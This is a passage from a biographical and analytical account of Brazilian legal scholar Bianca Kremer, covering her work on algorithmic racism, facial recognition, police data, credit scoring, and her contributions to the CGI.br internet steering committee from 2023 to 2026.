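Brazil still had no statute to fill the gap that the LGPD leaves for police data. Kremer wrote about this gap with F. S. R. Silva in a 2023 chapter on sensitive data held by security professionals, in a Konrad Adenauer Foundation book on facial recognition. She had also contributed to *Direitos fundamentais e processo penal na era digital* (Brito Cruz and Simão, 2022), a collection on criminal procedure in the digital age.

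The LGPD still requires the data protection authority, the ANPD, to give opinions on these excluded uses and request impact reports, and it generally bars private companies from handling an entire police database, according to the text published by the Câmara dos Deputados. Costa and Kremer add that people in this field are still protected by the law's general principles, such as necessity and non-discrimination, and by the rights to see and correct their data. A police lawyer might answer that the provision they rely on only specifies what Congress must put in a future statute. Which reading prevails could determine whether someone like Leitão can demand to know why a program matched his face.

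A commission of jurists had already drafted the missing statute, known as the "LGPD Penal", and delivered it to the Chamber in 2020. The draft had 68 articles, including a section on monitoring technologies, and was modelled on the LGPD and the European Union's 2016 directive on police data. No deputy had yet introduced it when Costa and Kremer wrote their article, but by December 2022 Kremer was describing it as a bill before Congress. The article says rules on the limits and possibilities of police data are urgently needed, which is hard to reconcile with a ban unless the ban is one of those limits.

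### Credit scores and a definition of algorithmic racism

Kremer's 2022 chapter on credit scoring, *Discriminações do sistema de pontuação de crédito*, returned to a subject from her thesis and considered gender as well as race. It appeared in a book on consumers edited by Juliana Oms. Brazil's credit-records law already forbids scorers to use a person's sex or ethnic origin, so discrimination is likely to come in through other data, such as income history. A woman who left work for three years to raise children may look riskier than a man who repays just as reliably, and a Black woman may also lose points for her neighbourhood.

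In 2023 CESeC published Kremer's booklet *Racismo Algorítmico*. In it, according to a paraphrase by Silva and Santarém in *Pelo enfrentamento do racismo no ambiente digital* (2026), she defines algorithmic racism as taking effect through discriminatory algorithmic biases, which mobilise racial prejudice and discrimination. That year she also wrote about predictive policing, including CrimeRadar, an Igarapé Institute tool meant to forecast when and where crimes would happen. The institute invited free trials in 2021 and suspended them the same year, after civil society groups complained about a lack of transparency.

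The definition is rather abstract, but it has the advantage that "discrimination" is already a legal term. Silva and Santarém, who work at the Institute for Research on Internet and Society (IRIS) in Belo Horizonte, made use of this in a submission to a federal consultation on racism on digital platforms. They reserved "online racism" for deliberate insults and used "algorithmic racism" for harm that a system causes even when nobody programmed it to. They then connected Kremer's definition with indirect discrimination in the Inter-American Convention against Racism, which has the force of a constitutional amendment in Brazil. Under the convention, an apparently neutral criterion can be discriminatory if it puts a particular group at a disadvantage. (Fernanda dos Santos Rodrigues Silva appears to be Kremer's co-author on the policing chapter, so this is probably not an outsider's endorsement.)

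The convention provides a binding rule that her thesis lacked. Under it, a victim need not prove intent, at least in a civil case, although a criminal conviction for racism still requires such proof. But the convention also allows a criterion that has a reasonable and legitimate aim or justification. A lender would argue that predicting default meets that test, and the court would have to decide whether the prediction justified turning away so many Black customers who would have repaid.

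## The Internet Steering Committee and later research, 2024–2026

Before joining the Brazilian Internet Steering Committee (CGI.br), Kremer had spoken to legislators as an outside expert. As a member, she helps write the advice the committee gives to regulators and the public. Since 2024, she has also researched biometric systems in public services and the cost of algorithmic racism to the Brazilian economy.

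### What the committee can decide

CGI.br has looked after internet governance in Brazil since 1995. According to the Coalizão Direitos na Rede's guide to the committee's 2026 election, it is neither a state agency nor a non-governmental organisation, and its 21 members are unpaid. Government bodies hold nine seats, business four, non-profit civil society (the "third sector") four, and the scientific and technical community three. Demi Getschko holds the remaining seat as an internet expert.

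The committee's most direct control is over Brazil's internet addresses. It sets guidelines for registering names that end in .br and for allocating IP addresses, the numbers that identify devices on the network. The fees from .br names go to NIC.br, a non-profit body that carries out the committee's decisions and runs research centres. On most other subjects, the committee can only study and recommend. It cannot pass a law, fine a company or order a provider to block a website.

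The committee's recommendations can still have a large effect. In 2009 it adopted the principle of net neutrality, under which providers may not slow down or favour traffic for commercial or political reasons, and Congress later included the principle in the 2014 internet statute. The coalition also credits the committee with coordinating a campaign against spam. The foreign press called Brazil the "king of spam" in 2009, but by 2015 the country had fallen to 25th in the ranking. The net neutrality example is solid, although the coalition has reason to praise the committee because it is seeking seats on it.

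Members try to reach consensus and avoid quick votes, so much of a member's influence comes from changing the wording of a text before the others agree to it.

### The 2023 election

Until 2003 the federal government chose every member of the committee. Since then, organisations in each non-government sector have elected that sector's members for three-year terms. Under the 2026 rules, an organisation must have existed for two years, represent at least a whole state, and show that it has done some work related to the internet. Groups that mainly do something else can qualify if, for example, they have run courses on online violence. Each third-sector organisation votes for one candidate. The four candidates with the most votes take the seats, and the next four become substitutes.

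This system rewards voters who coordinate. Suppose 100 organisations vote and 63 of them support a coalition with three candidates. If the 63 split their votes evenly, each candidate gets 21 and is sure of a seat, because the other 37 votes cannot put two rivals ahead of them. But if 50 of the 63 choose the best-known candidate, the other two may both lose.

In 2023 the Coalizão Direitos na Rede had three candidates: Kremer; the journalist Bia Barbosa, who had been on the committee since 2020; and Rodolfo Avelino, who teaches at the university Insper. They committed to a joint programme, *Plataforma em defesa dos direitos digitais* (2023), written by the coalition and its partner organisations. The programme is therefore evidence of what Kremer agreed to defend, but not of her own wording or priorities.

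Some of the coalition's demands closely matched Kremer's earlier work. It wanted an end to facial recognition in public security, a narrower demand than the ban on any discriminatory AI system that she and Ramon Costa had proposed in 2022. It also wanted a stronger data protection authority (ANPD), live broadcasts of the committee's meetings and a limit of two terms per member.

Another demand was a quota of at least 30% for women and Black people. It is unclear from the text whether the 30% applies to each group or to both together. If it applies to both together, white women alone could fill the quota, which would be odd given how much Kremer had written about Black women.

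All three candidates won seats, and Percival Henriques holds the fourth. Kremer attended the meeting of 22 August 2025 (CGI.br, 2025) and eight later ones up to June 2026.

### When to block an application

CGI.br's *Ata da Reunião de 19 de junho de 2026* (2026), the minutes of the June meeting, records several of Kremer's contributions. The minutes paraphrase the speakers, so the wording may not be hers. Ramon Silva Costa, who appears to be her co-author on facial recognition, attended as a specialist adviser to the committee.

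One item was a technical note on blocking applications. Blocks are often imprecise. For example, many websites can share one IP address, so a provider that blocks it to stop one site may cut off the others. Renata Mielli, who coordinated the meeting, wanted to acknowledge in the note that some blocks are necessary to fight crime, while explaining the damage they can do.

The draft described blocking as a measure of "última instância", or last resort. Kremer asked for "exceptional" or "highly exceptional" instead, though the minutes do not include her reason. "Last resort" is about the order of measures, so a judge who has already tried a warning and a fine may feel free to block, whereas an exceptional measure needs an unusually strong reason even after the others fail. "Instância" also means a level of court in Portuguese, so a lawyer could misread the original phrase as a reference to the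 highest court.

She made a second correction during a discussion of transparency. Frederico Neves, a director of NIC.br, argued that providers should be able to tell customers why they cannot reach a site. Marcelo Fornazin, from the scientific community, thought that court proceedings were already public and only needed to be put into plain language. Kremer reminded the members that blocks can also come from administrative penalties, which would not appear in court records. Mielli agreed with her, and the members unanimously approved the note with changes from Kremer and three others.

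### Children's data and age signals

Kremer's most substantial contribution that day concerned children's data, which she had studied in Leiden ten years earlier. The ANPD was preparing a guide to the ECA Digital, Brazil's 2025 law on protecting children online, and had invited comments. The committee's staff had drafted a response, due the following Monday.

Part of the draft was about age signals, which app stores send to apps to indicate roughly how old a user is. With these signals, an app can protect children without asking everyone for an identity document. Sending one uses personal data, so the store needs a legal basis under the LGPD. The staff recommended that the ANPD's guide name compliance with a legal obligation, under Article 7, item II, as that basis.

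Kremer praised the draft but thought this recommendation could create a loophole, because nobody had specified which data the stores would collect from children. A company might therefore present the committee's advice as technical approval for sharing children's data commercially. She suggested that the text refer to "legal bases that serve the best interest of the child". The text could still mention Article 7, but not on its own. She also asked for more transparency about which data companies use.

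Juliano Stanzani, from the Ministry of Communications, asked how this would work in the text. Kremer explained how legal bases work and repeated that companies could use the legal basis the committee had recommended as a pretext. She said the committee should therefore tie whichever basis a company used to the child's best interest.

Suppose a store tells a game that a player is under 12, and the game switches off chat with strangers. The law on children gives the company a reason to do that, but it does not require the company to pass the child's age to an advertiser who wants to sell toys. Strictly, the legal obligation would not have covered this second use even under the staff's draft. Kremer had therefore found a way to abuse the advice more than a gap in the LGPD itself, but it was reasonable to prevent that abuse because the data was about children.

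Mielli was inclined to agree with Kremer, though she also shared a concern about asking for consent before collecting age signals. If a parent refuses or never answers, the app may not be told that its user is a child, which would defeat the purpose of the signal.

Barbosa tried to address both problems. She pointed out that the LGPD provides for consent in cases involving children, and said that companies should collect the signals after obtaining consent but should not be free to use them however they liked. She did not want companies to claim that the LGPD prevented them from obeying the ECA Digital. She proposed that the text describe a legal obligation as only one of several possible bases, and that the committee recommend whichever basis best protected the child's interest.

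This kept Kremer's main idea and made it easier to apply, because it did not force every store to rely on consent. It also fitted the ANPD's 2023 position that organisations could use any of the LGPD's usual bases for children's data as long as the child's best interest prevailed.

The members agreed to address the misuse of age signals before sending the response to the ANPD. The solution is weak because "best interest" is vague. A toy company could argue that children benefit from seeing advertisements for things they like. A sentence limiting age signals to the protection of children would make that argument harder, and Barbosa's remark about purposes came close to suggesting such a limit.

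### Diversity in a research programme

A later item, closer to Kremer's work on discrimination, concerned CGI.br's choice of research groups for a programme on how AI affects the Web and on Brazilian participation in W3C, which sets web standards. Henriques reported that the criterion of "experience" was subjective and had biased the selection. He asked the committee to consider adding a group to avoid excluding anyone unfairly.

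Mielli opposed a fourth group because the programme was already expensive and the bias would remain. She preferred to revise the ranking using an objective diversity criterion. Barbosa agreed that extra places do not remove established privileges. She cited the committee's Youth programme, which had become more diverse after it made diversity a selection criterion instead of only a tie-breaker.

Kremer thanked Barbosa, praised Henriques for including diversity criteria and argued for solving the problem within the current selection. Stanzani feared that changing a selection already under way could put the whole call at risk, and wanted to treat the problem as a lesson for future calls.

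Both had a point. A requirement for experience can favour people who had better opportunities in the past, even if it looks neutral, much as a credit score based on income history can. Waiting for the next call would leave the groups that had just lost out without a remedy. But applicants had prepared their proposals under the existing criteria, and a committee that can reorder the results afterwards needs clear limits. Henriques noted that no result had yet come out, so the evaluation committee could still correct its ranking. The members took up the matter again after lunch because they disagreed about what they had decided that morning.

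The discussion was about diversity in general, and the minutes do not identify the groups the criterion disadvantaged. The discussion is therefore only indirect evidence of how Kremer applies her ideas about race on the committee.

### The AI bill

Kremer took part in the 2022 hearing of the commission of jurists whose draft became Bill 2338/2023, Brazil's main proposal for regulating AI. In its 2023 platform, which she endorsed, the coalition objected that bills in Congress weakened rights on the mistaken pretext of helping innovation, and called for careful drafting and real public participation. The platform did not name Bill 2338/2023, so her endorsement doesn't show what she thought of that bill.

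The Senate passed an amended version in December 2024 and sent it to the Chamber of Deputies, where a special committee began work on it in 2025. The Senate's version prohibits real-time facial recognition in public places, with exceptions for the police that include carrying out arrest warrants. Under the exception for warrants, police could probably keep using the cameras that found wanted people at the 2019 carnival. On this point, the bill is much closer to regulated police use than to the ban Kremer had supported.

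### Biometrics in Brazil and Germany

From 22 January to 21 February 2024, Kremer was a research fellow in the technology, power and domination group at the Weizenbaum Institute, a Berlin centre for research on digital society. According to the institute's profile of her, *Dr. Bianca Kremer Nogueira Corrêa*, she wanted to find out how much biometric systems had harmed marginalised people and to propose ways of auditing these systems for discrimination in public services. In Berlin she planned to compare Brazil with Germany, particularly how German public administrations introduce and oversee the technology.

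Audits would fill a gap in her thesis, which relied on other people's tests. In a basic audit of facial recognition, a researcher runs photographs of known people through the system and counts the false matches and missed matches for each racial group. This tests the software but not how the police use it, so a useful audit also has to examine where they put the cameras and what officers do with the matches.

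Germany is a helpful comparison for oversight because it has the statutory rules on police data that Brazil lacks, but it is less helpful for measuring racial disparities. Brazil's census asks people about their race or colour, whereas German official statistics generally record migration background, which does not identify Black Germans as a group. A month is also short for comparing two countries, so the fellowship is better seen as a contribution to a longer project.

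### The economic cost of algorithmic racism

Kremer also became a fellow of Data for Black Lives (D4BL), an American organisation that uses data science to improve Black people's lives. Her project there is "Economic losses induced by algorithmic racism in Brazil". According to D4BL's undated profile of her, she is collecting socioeconomic data and indicators on the platform economy, especially platform work and businesses that depend on data. The profile sets out her aims and approach but contains no results.

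She hypothesizes that algorithms help exclude Black people from decision-making and that this exclusion holds back Brazil's technology and productivity, leaving the country with fewer skilled workers and a less sophisticated economy than it could have. Her thesis, by contrast, dealt mainly with harm to people's autonomy and standing before the law. A monetary estimate of the harm might persuade officials and companies who are not moved by an argument about equality.

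D4BL describes the project's aim as finding a "correlation" between Brazil's technological inefficiency, its underdevelopment and racism in new systems, but the project's title refers to losses that racism "induced". A correlation would not show that racism caused the losses. Underdevelopment could lead companies to buy cheap, badly tested software, or the legacy of slavery could have caused both the economic problems and the racism.

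Data on individual workers would be more useful but would not remove the difficulty. Suppose Black couriers on a delivery app earn R$18 an hour and white couriers R$22. The app may give Black couriers worse orders, but they may also work in poorer areas, have slower vehicles or receive lower ratings from racist customers. A researcher could compare only couriers who work in the same area, but if racism explains why Black couriers work in poorer areas, that comparison would hide part of the harm. The evidence would be better if a company changed its algorithm in only some cities, because the researcher could then compare how the pay gap changed, but only the company is likely to have all the data.

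Even a proven loss to Black workers may not be a loss to Brazil as a whole. If an app gives an order to a white courier instead of an equally fast Black one, the white courier earns the money the Black courier would have earned. The treatment is unjust, but national output stays the same.

Refusing loans to Black business owners can cause a national loss, but a smaller one than the owners' own loss if the money is lent to others. Suppose a lender refuses 200 Black business owners who would each have earned R$5,000 with a loan. Together they lose R$1 million. If the lender gives the money to 200 other people who each earn R$3,000 with it, the economy as a whole loses R$400,000.

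The result also depends on what the algorithm replaced. If human loan officers would have refused 300 equally promising Black business owners from the same pool, the software reduced the damage even though it still discriminated against 200. An estimate that compares the software with perfectly fair lending measures the cost of racism in lending. To measure what the algorithm added, Kremer would have to compare it with the people it replaced.

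Despite these problems, a careful study with access to one platform's or lender's data could still produce a credible figure for that company. A figure for the whole country would need many more assumptions and be much easier to dispute.

### The 2026 election and Kremer's present roles

Kremer's term on CGI.br covered 2023 to 2026. In June, Bucco (2026) reported in *Governo publica regras para eleições de 2026 do CGI.br* that the government had named an electoral commission and set the criteria for organisations to take part. At the committee's June meeting, Fornazin warned that registration would coincide with the July university holidays, and the members extended the deadline to 10 August. They still wanted the government to appoint the winners in December, before the current term ended.

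According to the coalition's guide, voting was to run from 9 to 13 November, with results due on 19 November. The coalition planned to field candidates again. Its proposed two-term limit would have allowed Kremer to stand for a second term, but not Barbosa, who had already won two elections. It is unconfirmed whether Kremer stood or who won.

She was presumably still a committee member at the beginning of December 2026, since her term included that month, but the last meeting she is certain to have attended was on 19 June. Her post at IDP is certain only up to early 2024, when the Weizenbaum Institute described her as an assistant professor and project leader there. A few months earlier, the coalition had called her a *professora titular*, which normally means a full professor. D4BL also lists her, without a date, as a fellow and as an assistant professor at IDP.

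Kremer's October 2023 CV listed a book, *Algoritmos, Vieses Raciais e o Direito* ("Algorithms, Racial Biases and the Law"), as in press. It is unconfirmed whether the book has since been published.
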